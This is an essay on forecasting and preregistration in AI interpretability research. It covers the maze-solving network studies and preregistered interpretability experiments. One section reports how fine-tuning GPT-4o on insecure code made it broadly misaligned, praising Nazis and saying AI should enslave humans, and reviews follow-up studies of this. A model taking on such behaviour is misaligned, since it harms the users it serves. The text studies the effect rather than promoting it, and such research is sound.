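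The question about the network's goals had three possible answers. The Brier score for such a question is the sum of the squared errors over all the answers, so it runs from 0 to 2. Three people gave a full set of probabilities.

| One goal | Several goals | Something weirder | Score if "several" is right | Score if "weirder" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 1.14 | 0.14 |
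| 80% | 15% | 5% | 1.37 | 1.57 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% (equal guesses, for comparison) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A fourth person put 99% on "weirder" and would score nearly 2 or nearly 0, depending on how the question is resolved. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has multiple goals that depend on context, which makes the first respondent the best forecaster. But the March post said the network's goals were richer than "get cheese" and "go to the corner", and someone could reasonably call that weirder. The ranking therefore depends on the judgement of the team, whose own theory predicted several goals. The question would have been a better test if the team had specified what observation would settle it.

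### A predicted effect and one with the wrong sign

The team's clearest prediction, based on shard theory, was that the straight-line distance between the mouse and the cheese would affect the network's behavior, even between mazes with the same number of steps. Because of the walls, cheese that looks close may be many steps away. If training had taught the network simply to collect reward as soon as possible, only the number of steps should matter. Turner had proposed testing this before the project began, and no one had yet made the measurement when the team made its prediction. The March post gives no probability for the prediction.

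The team ran the network in 10,000 mazes and used logistic regression to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Logistic regression estimates the probability of an outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. Four distances helped predict the outcome, and three of them start or end at the fork, the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. A negative weight means the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as the distance grew.

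| Distance | Weight |
|---|---|
| fork to cheese, straight line | −0.62 |
| fork to cheese, in steps | −1.08 |
| cheese to corner, straight line | −2.79 |
| fork to corner, straight line | +1.33 |

With these four distances, the regression was right in 83.3% of new mazes, compared with 69.1% for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese.

The team correctly predicted the sign of the first weight, but not of the fourth. They had reasoned that a fork far from the corner looks less like the training mazes, so the cheese should attract the mouse less. They wrote that they were confused by the result, and suggested that it came from using too simple a statistical model.

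In a further analysis a month later, the team dismissed the fourth effect as a statistical artifact, for some good reasons. Used alone, the distance from fork to corner predicted no better than always guessing "cheese". It helped only in combination with other distances, and then its sign reversed. This often happens when measurements overlap, because a regression can give one too much weight and cancel the excess with an opposite weight on another.

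The reversed sign could also mean something. If *c* is the distance from cheese to corner and *f* the distance from fork to corner, both in the same units, then

−2.79c + 1.33f = −1.46c − 1.33(c − f)

The last term is largest when the cheese is much closer to the corner than the fork is, so fetching it takes the mouse roughly where it was already going. A network that tends to steer the mouse toward the corner might well steer it to such cheese more often. This explanation came after the result, so it would need a test on new mazes.

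The predicted effect had a similar weakness. The straight-line distance and the number of steps from fork to cheese are strongly correlated (0.89), so it is hard to tell which one matters. Removing either from the regression lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs, removing the straight-line distance didn't lower it at all. The team then called its evidence for the effect weak, and Turner regretted having made it a headline result. By October, Mini and colleagues were more confident. They reported that straight-line distance mattered after controlling for steps and that their findings mostly held across more than a dozen other networks. The prediction was probably right, but the effect is small.

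One respondent gave probabilities for the statements in the appendix. For the four distances in the table, they gave 70%, 73%, 90% and 35% to the claim that a shorter distance makes the mouse more likely to take the cheese. Their average Brier score on these is 0.07, which is very good. But they also gave 92% to the claim that fewer steps from cheese to corner would have this effect, and in the later regressions the sign of that distance's coefficient was reversed. Counting this as a miss adds a score of 0.85 and raises the average to 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, so a forecaster's record can depend heavily on which questions the researchers manage to settle.

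### Exceptions, and a prediction nobody booked

In some mazes the mouse went neither to the cheese nor to the corner. The team had expected to find a goal for each, and for a while they "wrote off deviations" as exceptions. In the March post, they call this a mistake they had only recently noticed and corrected.

The same expectation shaped the questionnaire. It defined a decision square as a place where the mouse must choose between the cheese and the corner, and most of its questions about behaviour concerned that choice. The outcome in the regressions was only whether the mouse reached the cheese, so a mouse that stopped halfway counted the same as one that reached the corner. Two respondents described other behaviour in their free answers. One expected the mouse to wander if the cheese was at the top left or bottom right, and the other expected it to get stuck between the corner and the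 cheese. Open questions can reveal possibilities that a list of probabilities leaves out, though the answers are harder to score.

The team recorded no prediction for their most striking result. The network has 128 grids of activations, called channels, at its halfway point, and the positive values in channel 55 marked the position of the cheese. Turner had a hunch that moving these values would move the mouse. He tried it at once and failed to write down a prediction, "in a fit of passion" in the March post's words. Setting a single activation to a large positive value often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze. The method worked best for places near the route to the top-right corner, and Mini and colleagues report that moving the real cheese worked better.

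Someone with a hunch strong enough to make them run an experiment immediately might have given it a probability of 80%, or given it 20% and been very excited about it. If the hunch proved right, the surprisal would be 0.3 bits in the first case and 2.3 bits in the second. The October paper calls several other results surprising, such as the finding that two edits with different purposes could work together without interfering, but it gives no earlier probabilities for them.

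Turner did record probabilities for a broader idea, that adding or subtracting activations could change what other networks do. Early in the project he gave 60% to the claim that this could quickly remove or modify the values of language models without retraining. He lowered this to 35% on 4 March and raised it to 65% five days later. After similar methods had become popular, he returned to the comments and claimed credit for having been "extremely prescient". If the claim about language models is true, the squared errors of his three forecasts are 0.16, 0.42 and 0.12, so his accuracy depends partly on which forecast is counted. A 60% forecast is only slightly better than a coin flip. It may still have shown unusual foresight if other researchers would have said 5%, but he had not asked them.

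The team also changed one of its measures after a disappointing result. If the eleven channels that seemed to track the cheese carry only its position, then copying their activations from another maze should change the mouse's behaviour only when the cheese is somewhere else in that maze. In March, the average change in the network's move probabilities was 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and 1.26% with it elsewhere, which Turner found a bit weaker than he expected. The October paper instead reports how often the network's preferred move at the fork changed, which was 11% of the time with the cheese in the same place and 40% with it elsewhere. The second measure is arguably better, since it is taken at the moment of choice. But without a number written down in advance, readers can't tell how large a gap would have supported the hypothesis.

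Turner promised to post the team's own answers in a retrospective, and the March post again promised a review of the predictions. No such review is among the later posts that the forum lists as linking to these pages. Most of the team's own forecasts are apparently still unpublished, although the outsiders' forecasts are public.

### The survey on emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that fine-tuning, a small amount of extra training, could make a language model broadly harmful. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw but doesn't mention the flaw. Afterwards, when asked questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes praised Nazis, said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

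In their conference slides for *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues call the finding "a coincidental discovery". They had trained the models for an earlier project on whether language models can describe their own behaviour. When asked, these models rated their own alignment with human values as low, so the team checked whether the rating was accurate. They had no hypothesis to register, but they still had time to find out what other people expected.

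Before releasing the paper, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the result. According to Evans, quoted in the blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*, participants read a long list of possible experimental results and judged how surprising each would be. The list mixed the real results with other plausible ones. Overall, participants found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility towards humans.

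This design was sensible because a mixed list hides which results are real, whereas asking only about the real result would have suggested that something odd had happened. The other items also provide a comparison, which is useful because people might rate almost any dramatic outcome as surprising. But Evans's description doesn't include the ratings for those items, so readers can't make the comparison. It also omits the number of participants, how the team chose them, and the scale they used. In a 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans calls the survey "a little survey" and adds no figures.

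*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up by another team, describes the survey in stronger terms, saying that the responses of "experts" showed the effect to be "highly unexpected". The supplement to the journal version of the original paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, says that its authors knew of no one who had predicted this kind of behaviour. The survey is evidence that the result was unexpected, but it doesn't show whether researchers would have given it a probability of 10% or one in a thousand.

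### People who said they had expected it

After the release, many people on social media called the result obvious. *On Emergent Misalignment* argues that most of them were misremembering what they had thought before. One person who claimed to have predicted the result had expected only that changing some of a model's preferences would change others unpredictably. That prediction was correct, but many other outcomes would have fitted it equally well.

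Evans's more useful reply was that the paper contains several findings and a good theory should explain most of them. Fine-tuning on lists of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, also caused emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not, and fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class mostly did not. Someone who expected the main result for the right reason should also have expected these results.

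The journal's referees for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* disagreed about whether the finding was surprising, according to the peer review file. One found the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising". Another wrote that it "isn't surprising", because earlier work had found a single direction in language models' activations that controls whether they refuse harmful requests. Training on a narrow dataset could therefore weaken refusal everywhere.

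These two views lead to different predictions. A model that has lost its ability to refuse should help people who ask for something harmful, but it has no particular reason to give harmful answers to harmless questions. Betley and colleagues compared their models with ones trained to accept harmful requests and found that the two kinds behaved differently. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) later added similar evidence. It reproduced emergent misalignment in another model and found no strong sign of it on a standard test of harmful requests. The earlier discovery about refusal may have given more reason to expect some kind of broad damage, but it did not predict the kind that appeared.

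### Predicting where the harm appears

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is expected after all, because the original model's activations predict it before the harmful training begins. They studied 12 combinations of a model and a harmful dataset. For each one, they averaged the original model's activations over the prompts in the dataset and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average:

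distance = 1 − cos(activation for the test prompt, average activation for the training prompts)

They then fine-tuned the model, collected its answers to the test prompts and had GPT-5.4 score them for evilness from 0 to 100. Answers to prompts closer to the training data tended to score higher. The average rank correlation between distance from the training data and evilness was −0.73, where −1 is a perfectly reversed order and 0 is no relation. For the models before fine-tuning it was only −0.07, so the nearby prompts did not simply produce evil answers in any model.

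The −0.73 figure uses, for each combination, the layer of the network with the strongest correlation. The researchers could identify that layer only after seeing the evilness scores, so a forecast made beforehand would probably have been somewhat less accurate. But Li and colleagues also report the correlation for each layer, and it is strong across many of them, so the relationship does not depend on choosing the best layer, though that choice may have inflated the number.

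Averaging probably inflated it more. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages. This removes much of the variation between individual prompts. Suppose the correlation for single prompts is *r* and the rest of the variation is independent noise. Averaging groups of 20 prompts at similar distances leaves the predictable part intact and divides the noise variance by 20, so the correlation becomes about

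r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/20)

A correlation of −0.23 is enough to produce one of −0.73. Distance may therefore predict well which kinds of prompt draw evil answers, but poorly whether a particular prompt will.

For the three datasets of bad advice on medicine, money or sport, open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the training data, so distance may partly measure how much freedom a prompt leaves for an evil answer. The researchers found no strong relation between open-endedness and distance for the fourth dataset, insecure code.

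The account also led to a new experiment. If closeness matters, harmful training data that looks like ordinary requests for advice should cause more misalignment than the same content written as code. Li and colleagues rewrote datasets from one format into the other, and the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. The result could have contradicted the prediction, so it is better evidence than a correlation found by comparing layers.

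The results were less favourable when the researchers changed the prompts at random. Adding a few meaningless tokens to a prompt or paraphrasing it often changed the evilness of the answers considerably, but distance hardly predicted how (correlations were between −0.23 and +0.07). A direction fitted to the evilness scores predicted this better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. But fitting it required answers from the fine-tuned model, so nobody could have used it as a warning before the training.

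Li and colleagues also reject the popular explanation that fine-tuning gives the model an evil persona. In models simply told to be evil, they found an average correlation of only −0.08 between distance and evilness. But that average covers four models with correlations from −0.66 to +0.69. In Olmo, the instruction produced a slightly stronger negative correlation than fine-tuning did (−0.66 compared with −0.65), so the correlation with distance does not distinguish the two explanations for that model.

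### Whether an explanation removes the surprise

The participants in Evans's survey were surprised that training on insecure code made a model harmful in general. Li and colleagues instead predict which prompts will draw the most harmful answers if the training does have this effect. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the prompts, so it would be the same whether evilness rose from 0.1 to 0.5 or from 10 to 80 as the prompts got closer.

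Evans describes the secure-code control dataset as basically the insecure one with the security holes removed. Because Li and colleagues calculate distance using the prompts and not the answers, the two versions should give nearly the same distances. Yet only the insecure version causes broad misalignment, so nobody in 2025 could have predicted the effect from distance alone.

The result was surprising because of what people expected at the time, and even a complete explanation can't change that. An explanation can show that people could have predicted the result, but only if it uses information they had and they could have chosen the right distance, layer and prompts without seeing the answers. One way to test this would be to fix all three, publish a predicted level of misalignment for a dataset that no one has yet used, and then train the model.

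The discoverers' own explanations need the same caution. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans suggests that a generally bad assistant may be easier for a model to learn than one that is malicious about code and kind about everything else, because the second kind of character rarely appears in the model's training text. This is plausible, though Evans says there is still no full explanation. But before the experiment, one could have argued just as easily that the model would learn only the narrow habit, because networks can memorise very specific behaviour.

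### Brittle findings and movable rates

Rao and colleagues challenge the effect on different grounds, calling it brittle. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned. About 40 safe examples in the second stage were enough to reverse most of the misalignment, and the third stage did not bring it back. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they used answers of similar length, they could misalign the model again.

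The uneven lengths explain why the model seemed to recover so quickly and permanently, but not why the risky advice made it misaligned. The experiments used one model and mainly one dataset. The researchers had expected that a model could move freely between the two states, and they found the problem with length after a result contradicted this. They were right to look for it, while the maze team instead dismissed unexpected behaviour as exceptions. In both cases, the researchers' expectations influenced which results they questioned.

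Other work suggests the basic effect is fairly easy to reproduce by training on bad advice. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, compared with 6% for the best earlier open model trained on insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models trained on medical, financial and sports advice, using 168 prompts outside those subjects. A commenter on *Model Organisms* objects that bad medical advice is much closer to bad relationship advice than code is to either. The commenter also notes that GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the eight questions its discoverers featured, but 5.7% of the time on questions they had registered in advance.

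The rates also depend on how the answers are graded. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on odd but harmless data. Of its coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.5% after training on toilet-related text. A rate of 5% after training on insecure code might therefore have little to do with the code being harmful. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates can also differ greatly in which harmful behaviours they show.

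A forecast that "the model will become misaligned" could therefore be judged right or wrong on the same set of answers. To be scored, it would have to specify the prompts, the judge, the cut-off and the rate expected from harmless training. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) comes closer to this with a system that predicts from the training data whether misalignment will emerge. The researchers score its predictions with the Brier score and other measures on 426 combinations of a model, a dataset and a type of misbehaviour. A good score would show that a system developed after the discovery can predict misalignment, but not what researchers expected in February 2025. The best evidence for that is still a survey without published numbers.

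## Interpretability experiments registered in advance

In 2026 several interpretability researchers went further than the maze team and preregistered their experiments. They fixed the hypotheses, the analysis and the rule for success before they saw the data, and many of their predictions failed.

Preregistration is still unusual in AI research. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021, but Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe the workshops as small, with few submissions. They also report that AI venues do not require preregistration. Each of the first four studies below is the work of one person.

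### A prediction that came out backwards

*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) tested a prediction about the geometry of Gemma 2 2B. Any two of a sparse autoencoder's directions define a plane, and Richards predicted that planes defined by two active directions would be more strongly curved than others.

The measure of curvature is called holonomy. Imagine carrying an arrow around a loop without ever turning it. On flat ground it comes back pointing the same way, but on a globe it comes back rotated. Richards did something similar with small loops in activation space, measuring lengths and areas by their effect on the model's next layer. If the arrow turns by an angle θ around a loop of area A, the holonomy is

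H = |θ| / A

For each of 390 Wikipedia passages, Richards measured three kinds of plane: one with two active directions, one with an active and an inactive direction, and one with two random directions. The registered rule compared the first two kinds. The prediction would count as corroborated if the 95% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely above a 25% increase, falsified if entirely below, and inconclusive if the interval included 25%.

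The planes with two active directions had about a quarter less holonomy, with an interval from 14% to 36% less, and the hypothesis counted as "falsified" under the rule. So did a second hypothesis, that holonomy grows the further an activation extends into the plane, although its interval ran from 20% less to 4% more and so included zero. A separate verdict for reversals would have distinguished these two results.

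None of the registered hypotheses predicted less holonomy in active planes, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer any of them. Richards offers several explanations after the fact. One is that the active planes used the strongest usable pair of directions, and the model may behave more smoothly along directions it uses heavily. Richards also found that stretching and shearing of the reference directions accounted for about 40% of the variation in the gap between the two kinds of plane, so the measurement may partly reflect something other than rotation.

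Richards changed the plan once before the data came in, because the required sample size had been estimated from activations at the wrong point in the model. The plan also included a measure of how unusual each loop's location was, based on the covariance of 390 activations with 2,304 numbers each. That is too few activations to estimate the covariance, so Richards used a simpler fallback that was also registered.

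### Two failed predictions about small transformers

Another researcher wanted to know when networks develop representations like the board in Othello-GPT. The researcher hypothesized that a network's activations contain a property if, and only if, the network needs that property to predict the next token, and tested this on transformers with at most 13 million weights.

The first registered test, dated 27 May 2026, used paths through mazes. To predict the next step, a network needs the current square and the goal, but not the starting square. The researcher therefore predicted that a probe for the starting square would be at most 10 percentage points more accurate on the trained network than on an untrained one. The probe was right 20% of the time on the trained network and 5% on the untrained one, a gap of 15 points.

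The researcher then weakened the hypothesis to allow that networks might also carry forward whatever appears at a distinctive place in the input, whether they need it or not. Four days later, the researcher made two new predictions about records of requests to a NASA web server in 1995. The size of the first response in a session should be decodable, because the network would carry it forward. The number of large responses so far should not be, because the network would have to calculate it and had no use for it. The first prediction was right, with a gap of 17 points. The second was wrong, with a gap of 29 points, or 22 with a control for position that the researcher added later.

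The server records were the only test of the carrying-forward idea, because the idea came from the maze result. But the researcher counts both results as tests the idea passed. The researcher is otherwise cautious, and gives the idea about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious attempt to refute it.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim that misses a numerical threshold set in advance can't be quietly reduced to a weaker one. In this study, without the limit of 10 points, the researcher could have called a gap of 15 small and kept the original hypothesis. The researcher did weaken the hypothesis, but readers can see when and why.

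### Scoring labels without reading them

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined a type of label score in which a language model judges whether marked tokens fit a feature's label. This type of score had failed to separate trained from random networks. Chen asked whether a rule that uses neither the label nor the passage could do as well as the language model.

In tests of GPT-2 features stored by Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring such features, passages in which the feature was inactive had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for the others. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in inactive passages, had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models and 0.5 for guessing.

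Chen then tried three rules that didn't require the number. Two worked, with accuracies of 0.905 and 0.924. Chen had found these rules by exploring the data, and then froze both and registered a confirmatory test on 500 other features. They scored 0.902 and 0.913, compared with 0.844 for the language models, which shows that the search had hardly inflated the original scores. On a small set of Gemma features, the evidence was inconclusive on whether the rules beat the language models.

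A further registered experiment tested whether clues of this kind change which features rank highest. Its rule was to report harm if scores on Neuronpedia's passages correlated more closely with a simple position-based score than with scores on passages without that clue. The correlations were 0.51 and 0.73 respectively, so the test did not show harm. Chen later planted a position clue in real data to check whether the rule would detect it. The rule reported harm in none of the 200 trials at each level of contamination, but the planted clue had barely changed the ranking, so there was little harm to detect, and it is still unknown how large a real effect the rule would miss.

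One registered criterion gave a misleading result. Chen trained a small model to score features and decided beforehand that it would count as relying on shortcuts only if it kept at least half its score when the label was blank. It kept 12%, so it did not meet the criterion. But an identical model trained without labels reached 83% of the full model's score, so most of the score was available without the labels. The first model was not trained on blank labels, which probably explains why it did so badly with one.

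### Grouping the parts of a network

The fourth study comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. After researchers split a network's weights into many small components, they need to work out which ones belong to the same mechanism. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* compares ten ways of grouping components. Mayner registered Fisher cosine as the favourite, which groups components that affect the network's output in similar ways. Its main rival, coactivation, groups components that matter on the same inputs.

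Mayner tested the methods on 20 small networks whose mechanisms were already known. The score was the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and averages 0 for a random one. Coactivation scored 0.992 and Fisher −0.012. Fisher scored lower on all 20 networks, which counted as a refutation under the plan's rules.

A threshold set in advance also ruled out a result that would have favored Fisher. On another 27 networks, built with known groupings, Fisher scored 0.36 and coactivation scored about zero. But Mayner had decided that a baseline would count as working only if it could distinguish pairs of components in the same mechanism from other pairs with an AUC of at least 0.60. Coactivation's AUC on these networks was 0.47, so Mayner did not count Fisher's lead as a win.

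For a language model with 67 million weights, the plan required that no document appear in both the data used for choosing settings and the data used for testing, but the stored text did not record where documents began or ended. Mayner therefore reported no verdict and wrote a new protocol for a different question, fixing it before calculating any test results. Coactivation came out ahead again under the new protocol. A further comparison required 256 matched pairs of components in each run, but there were none in the coactivation groups, so it also ended without a result.

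### Where the time stamp comes from

Readers can check that a plan came before the results only if someone other than the researcher recorded when the plan was submitted. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), a study of how language models represent quantities, has the strongest such record. Its plan was submitted to the Open Science Framework (OSF), an independent registry, before data collection.

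Most of the other studies use git, a program that stores successive versions of files, to date their plans. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) calls the git time stamp an "immutable mark", which is too strong because git takes the date from the researcher's own computer, and the researcher can change that clock or rewrite the history before sharing it. A plan uploaded to a public website before the experiment is better evidence, since the website may have recorded the upload and visitors may have seen the plan at the time. The compression project also includes a program to block publication of any result without an earlier plan, but it was never connected.

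Some researchers instead publish a hash, a string of characters that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the hash of a plan frozen at 09:16 on 26 October 2026 in a private repository. If the plan becomes public later, readers can confirm that it matches the hash. They can't confirm the time, which the paper describes as "not independently timestamped". *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) likewise states that "pre-registered" means local files with hashes.

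| Study | Where the plan's date comes from | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|
| *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* | an independent registry | the plan and its date |
| Richards | a public repository, with an archived copy | the plan, its one revision and the order of changes |
| Small transformers | a public repository | both sets of predictions and the order of changes |
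| *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* | a private repository | whether a copy of the plan matches the hash |
| Chen | files due for release on publication | only the rules, outcomes and deviations listed in the appendix |
| Mayner | the main text does not say | only the rules and outcomes it describes |

Richards's archived copy contains both the plan and the measurements, so its date can't show which came first. Readers have to rely on the repository's history to determine the order.

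### Predict, intervene, validate

A prediction is more convincing if it concerns networks that no one has trained yet. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, builds this into a three-step procedure. The worked example uses small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. The claim is about dimensions of their activations that stay the same whatever the input.

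- *Predict.* The researcher derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, registers it before generating the test data, and checks it on new networks. On 300 new networks, Bugaud's prediction had an AUC of 0.97. At the cut-off registered in advance, 97.8% of the cases it flagged were correct, and it found 92.0% of the cases it should have.
- *Intervene.* The researcher changes the weights or holds activations fixed, at several strengths and with controls, to see whether the mechanism causes the behaviour. In the example, all 393 changes to the proposed mechanism broke it.
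- *Validate.* The researcher tests the claim under different conditions without adjusting any settings. Bugaud's claim held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale.

Bugaud also reports that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses missed their registered thresholds. This may be the most useful number in the example, because it shows that a hypothesis could fail, which readers couldn't have known from seeing only the two that passed.

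The procedure suits claims about a whole population of networks, as Bugaud says. It is harder to apply to a claim about one large model, such as the finding that Llama-3.1-8B adds months with 28 particular neurons, because no one is going to train 300 new copies of Llama to test it. A researcher could still register predictions about new prompts, or about another model of similar size, but these would test a somewhat different claim.

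The procedure includes guidelines for how many networks each step needs. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) goes further by proposing a pilot to estimate the resources a convincing test would need. Researchers could then register this resource budget with the claim, as in clinical trials.

### When a run costs a dollar

The fullest argument for registration in AI research concerns a related kind of experiment, in which language models replace human participants in economic games or psychological tests. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that conferences, journals and funders should make registration standard for these experiments.

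Vaccaro illustrates the problem with anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just heard. The test combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the true answer, three ways of mentioning the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions of one experiment. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could choose a defensible version and report that language models are as prone to anchoring as people, that they are immune, or that their estimates move away from the anchor. Interpretability researchers have similar freedom when they choose a layer, token position and probe.

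Vaccaro's template asks researchers to record:

- the exact model version, the settings and the full text of every prompt;
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the threshold for success;
- what happens to refusals and malformed answers;
- which analyses are confirmatory and which are exploratory;
- how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and whether those trials shaped the hypothesis.

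A plan can include decisions that depend on a pilot, as long as it states the rule from the start. In one example, the researchers will add 500 tokens of context if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%. Someone who plans to check a finding across several models must list and report all of them. Success in all three planned models is much better evidence than success in three out of six with the failures left out.

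John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that registration makes little sense for experiments of this kind. If a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that the low price makes registration more necessary, because researchers can try many versions at almost no cost and readers never see those attempts. Medical researchers widely endorse registering reviews of existing studies, which also cost little to redo. Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem, because it lets others repeat the final version but doesn't reveal the earlier ones.

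The reply is right about the hidden search, but when experiments are quick to run, a time stamp is also weaker evidence that the prediction came first. The compression project's two pilots took about 15 minutes, including the verdicts, so someone could run them and then register a "prediction" of the results. That would be much harder with a clinical trial that takes years. In the template, researchers attest that they have not begun collecting data, but Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie.

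The record of earlier trials matters even when everyone is honest. Suppose a researcher tries 15 prompts, registers the one that produced anchoring and collects new answers. If the first success was a fluke, the effect will probably not appear in the new answers. But if that prompt does produce anchoring and the other 14 do not, the registered test will succeed, and readers will conclude that the model is prone to anchoring unless they learn about the other 14.

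On the other hand, when experiments are easy to run, researchers can also easily check a finding on new data. Chen could test the frozen counting rules on 500 further features without recruiting anyone, whereas a psychologist who finds a pattern in one sample may need months and a new grant to test it in another.

### How registration has fared in other sciences

Clinical researchers have registered trials for decades, and psychologists and neuroscientists widely adopted the practice in the 2010s. Their experience suggests that many researchers do not follow their plans, or at least do not report them fully.

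Peter Clayson and colleagues found 385 registered studies that used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Of these, 92 had led to published papers. According to The Transmitter's column *Null and Noteworthy*, only 15 of the 92 papers kept fully to their plans. The team checked eight items, including the hypothesis, the sample size and the rules for excluding data, and on average the papers matched 60% of what the researchers had registered.

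Clayson told the column that registration was "not the panacea we were hoping it would be", but doesn't suspect fraud. Busy researchers probably don't report small changes that they think make no difference. The other 293 studies, which could be counted only because they were registered, had no published paper. Some may have been unfinished, and others may have produced results that nobody wanted to publish.

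The evidence for Registered Reports is more encouraging. Vaccaro cites a 2021 comparison by Anne Scheel and colleagues as one sign that such reforms are working. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers, but in only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. The gap is too large to be chance, but it probably has more than one cause. Journals can't reject a Registered Report for an uninteresting result, and researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, such as when replicating someone else's finding.

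A claim to have preregistered can be false. In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that four laboratories had achieved a high replication rate by using rigorous methods, including preregistration. They also said they had preregistered their own analyses, but critics examined the project's records and found no registration for the analysis behind the main claim. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Protzko and colleagues accepted that the statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed the other criticisms. The critics could find the error because the project's records were open to them. Several of the interpretability studies do not yet have open records.

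### What an early date can establish

A trustworthy time stamp shows that the prediction came before the result, but not that the experiment was well designed. The study of quantities in language models had the best time stamp, and its plan was to choose a layer by how well a linear probe scored there. The probe had 4,096 coefficients and only 26 data points, so it fitted perfectly at every layer and the scores could not be used to choose one. The paper lists this among its deviations, but comparing the two numbers would have revealed the problem before registration.

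Researchers who register a prediction in advance still have to decide how to describe a miss. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, directions that make a model carry out a task when researchers add them to its activations. It registered a range for the average score on each of 12 tasks, and all 12 scores were above their ranges. For turning words into the past tense, the range was 0.35 to 0.55 and the score was 0.91. The paper marks six of the predictions as falsified and the other six as partially confirmed, because they missed by less. It would be more accurate to say that the researchers underestimated the method on every task. Readers can see this because the ranges appear next to the results.

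*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) reports outcomes more strictly. It lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, and never reclassifies an unscorable prediction as a pass or a failure. It also names in advance the results that would refute whole groups of predictions. Seven of these applied, and two occurred.

Few plans record how confident the researchers were. An exception is *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a paper on what goes wrong in model merging. The researchers attached probabilities to some of their predictions before running the main experiments. They also gave a 55% probability that one of their signals was real and not a product of low-precision arithmetic. This turned out to be wrong, but the surprisal was only 1.2 bits, slightly more than the 1 bit for a coin flip. Without the stated probability, a reader might have thought the result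 was very surprising.

A failed prediction can also leave the main question open. *Before the Choice* (2026) used a registered probe to look for information about an option that a language model had not chosen, and the probe performed close to chance. Either the information was not accessible in the activations, or the probe could not read it. The researchers closed the hypothesis as not met and treated the test data as used up, so they needed a separate study to decide between the two explanations.

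A correct prediction can still be inconclusive. Gurnee and Tegmark could have registered a prediction that their probe on Llama-2-70B would locate places around the world with an R-squared above 0.8. The prediction would have come true, but a high score was likely whether the model represented each place's coordinates or only its country. To distinguish these possibilities, they would also have needed to choose a measurement that would come out differently under each, and to write down both expected results.

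## How to write an expectation down, and the case against it

A one-page form is enough for researchers to check, before running an experiment, whether its possible results would distinguish between their hypotheses. Existing registration templates mostly cover the analysis, so the form below adds what each hypothesis predicts and with what probability.

### A form for one study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations represent the weekday of a date in its input, for example that 14 March 2014 was a Friday. The study and all its numbers are invented.

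| What to write down | Entry for the weekday study |
|---|---|
| Property | the weekday of a date given as day, month and year |
| Model and layer | an open model with 8 billion weights, layer 16 of 32, at the date's last token |
| Measure | how often a linear probe picks the right weekday for new dates (guessing gives 14%) |
| Hypothesis 1, calculation | the model works out the weekday of any date |
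| Hypothesis 2, recall | the model has learned the weekdays of dates that texts often mention |
| Null model | 20 copies of the network with random weights |
| Result that would change the author's mind | a high score on recent dates and a low one on remote dates |

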